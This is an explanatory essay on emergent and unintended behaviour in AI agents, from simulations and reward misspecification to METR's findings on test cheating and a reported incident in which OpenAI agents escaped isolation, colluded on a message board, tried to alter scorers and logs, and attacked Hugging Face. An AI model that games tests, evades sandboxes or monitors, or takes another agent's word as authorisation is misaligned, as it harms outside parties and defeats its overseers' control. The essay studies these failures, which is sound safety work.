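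A larger simulation, Project Sid, put up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. They became farmers, miners and guards, followed collective rules such as taxation, and spread religious ideas between settlements. No one scripted this behavior either, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably contain many descriptions of such roles. They describe a "thin line between emergence and retrieval", since a norm that agents converge on may have developed through their interaction or been learned in pretraining.

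Naming games, in which agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for something without central coordination, are a cleaner test of emergence. In several studies with language models, one convention spread through the whole population. Groups developed strong preferences even when each agent appeared unbiased on its own, and a small committed minority could overturn an established convention. Pretraining might explain why a model slightly favours one name, but it does not readily explain a preference that appears only in the group, or a convention that changes once enough agents refuse to follow it. These results fit the definition of weak emergence much better than the appearance of farmers in Minecraft does.

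### Whether cooperation requires something at stake

The older simulations that inspired this work tested whether cooperation could arise among self-interested agents. The programmer gave each agent a payoff, and the agent acted to increase it. In November 2026, Downes, Milletich and Hirst of Amazon Web Services argued in *Same Method, Different Task* that language-model agents lack this essential self-interest. The researchers accept that conventions and communities form among such agents, but deny that the agents can genuinely cooperate or defect.

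Their argument starts from computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with enough computing power beat hand-written expertise. In Sutton's examples, both approaches always address the same task. A hand-written chess program and a brute-force search both try to choose winning moves. Social simulation, they argue, changed the task by replacing agents that pursue payoffs with models that predict text. A predictor gains and loses nothing from the events it describes. Cooperation is only a problem for someone who could do better by acting against the group, so an agent with no interests can imitate cooperation but cannot face that choice. Text also doesn't fully reveal people's incentives, because it records what they did but rarely what they would have gained by doing something else.

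Downes and colleagues ran 540 agents from three model families in groups of four. In each of eight periods, an agent could request up to 36 units of material from a shared store. Some agents only read a description of the payoffs. Others had a reserve of 50 units, used 20 per period to operate, and left the game permanently if the reserve ran out. To survive, these agents had to request an average of about 13.75 units per period, or (8 × 20 − 50) ÷ 8. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before the full run, which is rare in this field.

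Afterward, the surviving agents stated how much they would take for each amount the others might take. If the others took little, Llama agents with a reserve asked for 12.1 units less than those without one, and Amazon's Nova agents with a reserve asked for 8.8 less. Both amounts were close to what the agents needed to survive. Having a reserve did not change Claude's answers. No agent in any group was a free rider, meaning one that takes the maximum whatever the others do. In a well-known experiment with a different game, about 30 percent of people were free riders.

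The experiment has a serious flaw, which Downes and colleagues admit. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was empty, and the store always refilled. One agent's choices could not affect another's outcome, so the agents could not exploit each other and faced no dilemma. They conclude that the pilot tests how agents respond to lasting consequences and does not test cooperation.

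They do see a hint of disinterest in the 22 to 32 percent of agents that ran out of reserves although they could have taken more without harming anyone. But the agents had read about a shared store that needed time to recover, and a self-interested person who believed this might also have held back. The Claude agents that failed requested 13.4 units on average, only 0.35 below the survival threshold. Such a small shortfall seems at least as likely to come from poor arithmetic as from indifference to survival.

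Downes and colleagues discuss several rival explanations for the lack of free riders. The agents in each condition had identical prompts, so they may have been too similar to produce any, and agents with different backgrounds and preferences might behave more like a human population. Other researchers blame poorly designed environments, which a pilot without a dilemma cannot rule out.

The best reply is that a model can have something at stake within a game without special training. Downes and colleagues concede that a model with fixed weights could in principle pursue an objective that depends on its situation, such as keeping its reserve above zero. They also cite a study in which reasoning models became free riders in public goods games, so language-model agents sometimes defect. They answer that these models act on incentives stated in the prompt and have none of their own.

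That answer is hard to reconcile with how they treat older simulations. They call the economist Thomas Schelling's agents "crude but *interested*", yet those agents' interests were also rules that somebody wrote down. If a line of code can give an agent an interest, it is not obvious why a line in a prompt cannot. The difference may be reliability, since a coded rule always governs what the agent does, while a language model may not follow its instructions and may instead reproduce patterns from its training data. In that case, the useful question is how consistently a simulation's agents pursue their assigned payoffs, which researchers can measure.

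Downes and colleagues propose comparing three kinds of agent in games with real conflicts of interest: ordinary text predictors, predictors that face lasting consequences during a game, and agents whose training depends on those consequences. They expect only the last kind to produce a human-like mix of cooperators, free riders and punishers. Agents with playbooks would make a useful fourth group, because their behaviour can change in response to wins and losses while the model's weights stay the same.

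## Unintended strategies in more capable AI agents

In NetHack, only a stronger agent got far enough to exploit the Oracle task's faulty check. If that is typical, a reward that works well with one generation of agents may fail with the next.

### Nine faulty rewards and agents of different sizes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine rewards they knew were faulty and trained agents of varying ability on them. They also scored each agent on a "true" reward, which represented what a designer would want and was never given to the agents. Most comparisons varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

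| Environment | What the true reward measures | Faulty rewards | Larger networks did worse | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 policy | Health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Points, smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Expected cost to the patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A sensible designer could have made any of these mistakes. When designing a traffic reward, they might give too little weight to lane changes, use average speed instead of journey time, or measure speed only near a junction because sensors everywhere would cost too much.

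With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward than smaller ones. In four of those cases, the drop was abrupt. Beyond a certain size, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the faulty reward (the proxy) rose quickly while the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

### A car that never joins the highway

In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of the automated ones. The designer wants short journeys, but the agent's reward is the average speed of the traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, so that nobody on the highway had to slow down.

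The table uses invented numbers to work through an example with 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 3 km to travel.

| | The car merges | The car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 19 highway cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (the proxy) | 26.7 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| Average journey time | 113 seconds | 140 seconds, if the car is stuck for 15 minutes |

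A stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but its journey time can keep growing. In this example, stopping makes the average journey longer once the car has been stuck for about six minutes. High speed and short journeys are nearly the same thing as long as every car keeps moving, which is probably why the proxy looks reasonable.

### How far the pattern holds

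The paper's main example is the stopped car, but average speed was an unusually poor proxy on this road. It was the only proxy Pan and colleagues tested that tended to fall when the true reward rose. Larger networks also exploited proxies that usually rose and fell with the true reward. The correlations between proxy and true reward were higher early in training than at the end, so a designer who tests a reward on a weak agent will overestimate how reliable it is.

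More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, where a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies, one faulty reward paid the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The game's other faulty reward penalized jerky movement too little. Larger networks did not do worse with this reward, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. The effect of greater capability can therefore depend on whether it comes from a larger network or longer training.

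Two of the five failures are also debatable. The insulin agent reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar and failed only because the true reward measured the financial cost to a patient with little money. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. Many patients would want the extra insulin anyway. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost points because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an outbreak. The three traffic cases are much clearer evidence that greater ability can make outcomes worse.

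Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from trends will not catch every failure, because an abrupt shift gives little warning. In the merging task, the shift is abrupt partly because a car either joins the highway or doesn't.

Another experiment tested whether bad agents could be detected by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each of three detectors was scored by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On the task with the stopped cars, the detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent. Each did fairly well on some tasks, but none stayed above 60 percent on all five.

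### Anecdotes about pretrained models

Those networks were tiny by today's standards and had no knowledge of the world beyond their task. *AI Finds A Way*, the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, includes cases with pretrained models, which do have such knowledge. Its 26 anecdotes draw on the work of more than 100 researchers. The scientists involved gave first-hand accounts of the 16 newly documented cases. The other 10 come from interviews and publications, and Dharna's team sometimes contacted the original researchers for more detail.

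They looked for behaviour that turned up while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will blackmail or deceive someone. This makes it more believable that the behaviour surprised people, but it also means the collection offers little evidence about the situations that safety researchers construct.

Dharna and colleagues argue that pretrained models have not removed the old failures and can even "supercharge" them. One of their examples is ACES, a system that Pourcel and colleagues built to produce varied programming puzzles:

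1. One language model receives a set of target skills, such as recursion or string manipulation, and writes a puzzle with a solution.
2. The system runs the code to check that the solution works.
3. A second language model reads the code and labels the skills it requires.
4. The system files the puzzle in an archive under those labels. The aim is to fill as much of the archive as possible.

The ten skills allowed 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰, counting the empty one). In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began adding comments at the top of its code that listed complex skills as required for the puzzle, though the code itself was simple and unrelated to them. The second model copied the skills from the comments. Most of the archive filled up, and the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of sophisticated problems.

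The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments. Dharna and colleagues call the comments lies, but selection could produce them without any intention to deceive. A puzzle with an exaggerated comment lands in an empty part of the archive and is kept. If the first model then sees archived puzzles as examples, as is common in such systems, it will tend to write more such comments.

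This loophole could not have existed in Sims's or Krčah's experiments, because a formula that measures height does not take comments as input. Replacing the formula with a language model removes some loopholes and adds others. Rainbow Teaming is a system that searches for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely. It found strange prompts that led the evaluator to label safe responses as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to fool.

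Other cases closely resemble older ones. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, produced code that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Software evolution had already produced a program that deleted its answer files. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments automatically, responded to a two-hour time limit by editing its code to allow four hours. Language models are trained on a great deal of code that sets time limits, so they depend less on luck to find such an edit than random mutation does.

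These cases clearly show that pretrained models still exploit faulty objectives. The claim that pretraining makes the problem worse has less support, because testing it would require comparing agents with and without pretraining on the same tasks. In one anecdote from this part of the collection, Claude 3 Opus answered a question correctly and said that someone had probably planted the relevant sentence as a test, which is not a failure.

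One case includes a comparison between agents, and its evidence is mixed. Researchers trained a Minecraft agent, already pretrained on human play, with rewards for obtaining certain items. A glitch in the game can make an item appear in the player's inventory without being crafted. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect these ghost items, so it never had a real crafting table and could not make better tools. A version with additional training on the first few minutes of human games, when people make tables and simple tools, did not do this. The researchers think it already knew how to craft items properly. Once an agent can use real tools to earn larger rewards, collecting ghost items becomes the less rewarding option, much as dropping the sphere did in XLand.

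### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Loopholes also affect measurements of how capable an agent is. METR, a nonprofit research group, tests agents on software tasks and reports a "50% time horizon". An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not measure how long the agent can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

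When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

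Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds three times without cheating, passes four times by cheating and fails three times. The table shows the success rate under different ways of counting the four cheating attempts, alongside METR's estimates for the real model.

| How cheating attempts count | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
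|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | 70% | more than 270 hours | none stated |

In the invented example, the same ten attempts give a horizon below, at or above 16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

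Choosing among these figures requires knowing what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, although it may have cheated because that was easier. Counting it as success measures how well the model obtains passing scores, which is a real skill but not the one METR wanted to test. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model cheats on typical tasks. If it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining attempts overstate its ability. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

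METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. For comparison, its interval for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran from 75 to 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research.

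If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other model without being much more capable than the best of them, its ability cannot fully explain the cheating. Differences in training probably contributed. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring because, if it and OpenAI could detect this, they would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR says it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to hide it, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to pass a test without changing what they did elsewhere. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes a fall in detected cheating hard for outsiders to interpret. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change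 its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Two weeks later, OpenAI agents went much further in trying to pass a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure.

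Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified vulnerability, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

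Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone without internet access. The agents bypassed these restrictions, communicated with one another, and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

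The main message board began when one agent concluded its task was impossible and left a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing there. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says this happened within four hours of the start.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent days trying to make a false solution look genuine. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some tried to find out how the scorer worked or interfere with it, and others looked for ways to alter the records of their actions.

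One agent with a large remaining budget directed much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments. Agents adopted rules such as asking others to "hold" while they worked on something shared, and allowing objections before a risky step. These rules did not always work well. In one case, an agent waited about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

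Some agents also gave up their own chance of success. To learn what happened after an agent submitted its answer, the group recruited agents that had little time left and had them end their runs and send back information. One agent hesitated because it still had much of its budget, but others pressed it to go ahead, and it reasoned that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. These agents had no shared reward. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of training in which agents did have permission to work together.

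### What METR thinks the agents wanted

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. But METR later reported that the agents already had the flags, and that many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution. They seemed to attack Hugging Face mostly because they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. Some also looked for solutions to particular tasks, or for access that might help the group. OpenAI still considers the search for solutions online a primary cause of the incident, though it agrees that many agents kept going because of their beliefs about the scorer.

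METR's evidence is unusually detailed, including about 1,300 agent records with the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. But two METR researchers and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had only six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed. The broad motive appears so often in the agents' reasoning and messages that it is unlikely to be an artefact of this method, but descriptions of how clever or well organised the group was deserve more caution.

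The agents gained nothing. OpenAI calls the incident a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned incorrectly about how the scorer worked. They attacked another company to get around a check that did not exist, and ignored a loophole that would have worked. This differs from a standard reward loophole like the one in CoastRunners, where the boat circled because circling earned points.

Rewards during earlier training may explain this persistence better than the test's scoring does. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in the testing system to copy the original, and received a high reward. In one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common, and the reward then reinforced them. Training may thus have given the agents a general tendency to search for the hidden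 parts of a test, which they kept even where it was useless.

### What people had expected

There were early signs that the agents might not stay isolated, as OpenAI had expected them to. Agents first left messages for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff removed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people leading this response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

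OpenAI could have foreseen the general kind of behaviour, since some of its staff had already observed it. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about an imaginary check. But OpenAI did not need to predict that to keep the tests paused until it understood how agents had got past the controls.

METR's June reassurance also seems weaker after July. It rested partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models it used internally, but the monitoring that reads models' reasoning did not run on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight for its review, so this estimate may not show how well monitoring would catch a new kind of behaviour.

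The setup around the model also mattered. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Such a large difference within a single model is evidence against treating misconduct as a direct result of capability.

Even a hundredfold reduction in misbehavior may not be enough when many agents run at once. If 10 percent of 20,000 agents misbehaved, such a reduction would still leave 20. A single request for help was enough to start the main message board, where agents that would not have looked for a way out on their own could learn about one.

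### Similarities to the simulated worlds and differences from them

OpenAI's account of the incident includes an animation of the boat from CoastRunners. The comparison is fair in that both times, training rewarded a measurable result that differed from what the designers wanted, and the environment allowed actions they had not considered. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The older cases divide in nearly the same way, into reward loopholes and simulator loopholes. In this incident, training had rewarded agents for getting around tests, and the controls as coded permitted an escape their designers thought they had ruled out.

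More capable agents know much more than simpler ones. A seeker in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game found box surfing after hundreds of millions of games, without knowing that physics normally forbids it. The ExploitGym agents could read about the benchmark, form a theory of how it worked and plan several steps ahead. This let them find loopholes much faster, but they could also act on a false theory. An evolved creature cannot waste days on a scoring rule that exists only in a paper, because selection responds only to scores the creature actually receives.

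Unlike Sims's falling creatures, the agents also recognised that some of their actions were wrong. Some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Others had doubts but continued. In an example from OpenAI, an agent noted that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Designers can train agents on such decisions, which they cannot do with an evolving population of blocks. For instance, they can reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is doing so.

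A model's written reasoning can give people an earlier warning than its behaviour alone, but Dharna and colleagues caution that it may not reveal everything the model computes and may become less reliable as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. METR gives OpenAI some credit for not training its models against their written reasoning, since doing so would pressure them to hide their intentions.

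The biggest difference is in the stakes. When Krčah's tall creatures turned upside down to score as jumpers, he could change a formula and start again. Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the experiment, had to find and expel the intruders. Real equipment raises similar problems even when nobody has cheated. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller that kept the plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again, because the strain could have broken the machine. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

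## How emergence and surprise are measured

Most claims that a behaviour was emergent or surprising rely on reports from the people who saw it. Researchers have proposed several tests and formulas as alternatives. Some are based on how a simulated world's rules relate to what happens in it, and others on what an observer knew or expected, so a behaviour can score high on one measure and low on another.

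### A test that requires a surprised observer

In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that colleagues called striking results "emergent" and then stopped looking for the cause. They proposed a test, modelled loosely on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, with three conditions:

1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
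2. **Observation.** An observer who knows the design describes the overall behaviour of the running system, in a language L2.
3. **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are different, and the observer cannot easily see how the interactions described in L1 cause the behaviour described in L2.

The designer and the observer may be the same person. In hide-and-seek, L1 covers positions, forces, grabbing and locking, while L2 has words such as "shelter".

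Langton's ant passes the test. The ant moves one cell at a time across a grid of black and white cells. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. On an all-white grid, the first four moves take the ant around a two-by-two square and turn all four cells black. On the fifth move it lands on a black cell, so it turns left and leaves the square. After thousands more moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction, for reasons that are not apparent from the two turning rules.

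One wall-following robot has a behaviour that steers it away from obstacles and another that steers it toward walls. The roboticist Luc Steels called its wall following emergent because nothing in the robot senses or uses the idea of keeping a constant distance. Ronald and his co-authors disagree, since anyone who knows the two behaviours can work out the result. The robot turns toward the wall when it is too far away and turns back when it is too close, so it ends up driving alongside.

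The result of the test depends partly on how much the audience has already seen, so it can change even if the system doesn't. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a simulation of birds that follow three rules: avoid crowding, match the neighbours' heading, and stay near them. The flock parts around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side. Ronald and colleagues say this was a clear case of emergence at the time but may no longer pass, because the technique is now so common in computer graphics.

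In their view, the important measure is how quickly the surprise fades once an observer tries to connect the two languages. This separates some cases. Box surfing surprised OpenAI's team, but it stops being puzzling within a minute to anyone who learns that the simulator pushes agents even when they are not touching the floor, whereas Langton's highway stays puzzling. Quick fading suggests that the designers missed something they could have found on paper, while slow fading suggests that there was no short argument to find. The measure is especially vulnerable to hindsight, because a judge who already knows the explanation tends to underestimate how hard it was to find.

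Many systems also pass the test. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) apply it to evolved robots and to neural networks that classify patterns, and both pass because even their designers cannot fully explain why they work. They therefore distinguish three grades of surprise. A mail cart that follows painted lines should produce "unsurprise". An evolved robot that clears 72 percent of the litter from an office, along paths its builder cannot explain, is an "unsurprising surprise", because the builder chose evolution to get a solution nobody had designed. A "surprising surprise" is a result outside anything the builder had in mind. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, they describe a hypothetical face scanner that recognises 98.5 percent of faces in the laboratory but 2.3 percent on its first day at city hall, where the lighting is different.

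By this grading, a new gait from one of Sims's creatures was probably an unsurprising surprise, while the swimmers that gained free energy by twitching were a surprising surprise. The grades are useful, but they still depend on personal judgement.

### How much simulation a fact requires

Bedau's weak emergence does not depend on anyone's feelings, but it too is all-or-nothing, because a short cut around simulation either exists or doesn't. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed treating emergence as a matter of degree, so that a fact is more emergent if deriving it takes more simulation.

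In the Game of Life, four ticks of simulation are enough to predict the future of a lone glider, while the R pentomino had to be simulated for 1,103 ticks before it settled. Predicting its future from there also required an argument that the leftover blocks and blinkers would persist and that the departing gliders would never hit anything, because a finite run alone cannot show what happens on every later tick.

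A run of 1,103 ticks proves that 1,103 are enough but doesn't rule out a smaller number, so in practice the measure gives upper limits. It also depends on which kinds of reasoning are allowed besides simulation. Without mathematical induction, nobody could get from "four ticks move the glider one cell" to the glider's position at every later time, and the glider would look much more emergent. In a physics simulator, the count also depends on the time step, since halving it doubles the number of steps without changing the behaviour.

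It is easy to confuse whether agents can carry out a strategy with whether training will lead them to it. A few seconds of simulated play can show that a seeker can ride a box, if one knows which actions to try. Showing that training will lead seekers to ride boxes took about 380 million episodes of 240 steps, or roughly 91 billion steps, and nobody knows a much shorter way. OpenAI's designers could have quickly checked that box riding was possible but had no reason to try, and they had no quick way to check whether training would produce it.

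A short cut for predicting a simulation's large-scale properties sometimes becomes available only after the simulation has been run. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) fitted simple formulas to data from finished runs of the Game of Life, and the formulas then predicted its large-scale properties well. A model built to derive the same properties from the behaviour of single cells failed badly. Schmickl calls this strong emergence, which seems an overstatement. The failure of one model does not show that the rules leave anything out, because running the rules produces the properties every time.

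Bedau's definition and Hovda's measure share another problem: they rely on the amount of simulation needed, which measures how hard something is to predict, and noise is very hard to predict. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* points out that Bedau's original definition lets large-scale randomness count as weakly emergent. Hovda's measure would also score a chaotic pattern that takes a million ticks to work out higher than a glider.

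### Structure that a limited observer has to learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to separate structure from noise. They imagine an observer who describes some data with a program that has to run within a time limit T. The description has two parts: the program itself, and the extra bits needed to specify the actual data once the program has made its predictions. The observer picks the program P that makes the total as short as possible:

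total = length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

Here P(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data X. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, written S_T. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures what remains unpredictable. A long series of coin flips has a high H_T but almost no epiplexity, because the best program just assigns equal probability to heads and tails on every flip. A row of alternating zeros and ones has low epiplexity and low H_T.

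The researchers tested this on elementary cellular automata, which are one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

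| Rule | Behaviour | Unpredictable content (H_T) | Learnable structure (S_T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

Each of these rules fits into eight bits and ran for the same number of steps, so neither rule length nor run length explains the difference.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. They add up how far the network's error on each new batch of data exceeds its final error. If the errors on five successive batches were 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits (invented numbers), the estimate would be 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits. The estimate is zero for pure noise, because the error never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the error falls almost at once. This quick method rests on a heuristic argument.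 A stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, though the two mostly agree on which data contain more structure.

For emergence, Finzi and colleagues compare two observers, a slow one with time limit T₁ and a fast one with a much larger limit T₂. Let Φ be one step of the world's rule, Φᵏ the same rule applied k times, and X the starting state. A world is "epiplexity-emergent" if both of these hold as it gets larger:

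- S_T₁(Φ(X) given X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) given X) stays within a fixed limit.
- S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) given X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) given X) grows without limit.

Both observers can predict one tick of the Game of Life by applying its rule. The fast observer can predict many ticks by applying the same short rule repeatedly. The slow observer doesn't have time to do this, so it has to learn about gliders, guns and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. A larger board has room for more kinds of pattern, so the difference in program length should keep growing with board size. The researchers have not proved that it does, and expect a proof to be difficult.

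The evidence comes from rule 54. One network had to predict the final row directly, and another could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased, presumably because it was learning more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. That network had probably found the short rule and had enough computing power to apply it 48 times. So the vocabulary of gliders and collisions is worth learning only for observers who can't follow every cell, including anyone who watches the Game of Life for long.

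This also explains how self-play can create information. The rules of a board game and the learning algorithm take up little space, but a trained network such as AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, takes up megabytes. In standard information theory, a deterministic computation adds practically no information. But the trained network contains a great deal of new information for an observer who cannot rerun thousands of hours of training.

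Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, without identifying it. A reader could not tell from the score whether the structure was a clever shelter or a bug in the collision code, or whether the designers had expected either.

### Outcomes that are easier to describe than to produce

Simplicity Theory, which the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles developed, brings expectations back in. It defines the unexpectedness of a situation as

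U = C_W − C_D

C_W is the length of the shortest instructions that would make the world produce the situation, given how the observer thinks the world works. C_D is the length of the shortest description that would let the observer pick out the situation. A situation is unexpected if it is simpler to describe than to produce, that is, if C_D is less than C_W.

*Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) illustrates this with a lottery that draws six numbers between 1 and 49. Each number takes log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits, so any draw takes about 34 bits to produce. An ordinary draw takes about as many bits to describe, so its unexpectedness is close to zero. But 1-2-3-4-5-6 can be described as "the first six numbers". If that description takes 6 bits (an invented figure), the draw's unexpectedness is 34 − 6 = 28 bits. *Simplicity Theory and Probability* (Dessalles, 2008) converts unexpectedness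 into a probability with the formula p = 2^−U, which here gives about one in 270 million. This is how improbable the draw should seem to people, although it is as likely as any other draw.

The measure explains why people retell some strategies and not others. "The seekers ride boxes" is a short description, but producing the behaviour takes a long sequence of actions and a quirk in the movement rule. The random jostling of untrained agents is at least as hard to foresee in detail, but its exact description is about as long as the instructions for producing it, and people don't retell it.

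Both quantities depend on the observer. A designer who believes that a rider cannot push a box would need very long instructions to make the world do it, perhaps including a change to the physics, while an engineer who remembers writing the movement rule would need only a few lines. We can't measure these lengths directly in a person's mind, so any number, like the 6 bits above, depends on an assumed language. The theory's foundations are also unsettled, and *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) presents its arguments for the measure as conjectures.

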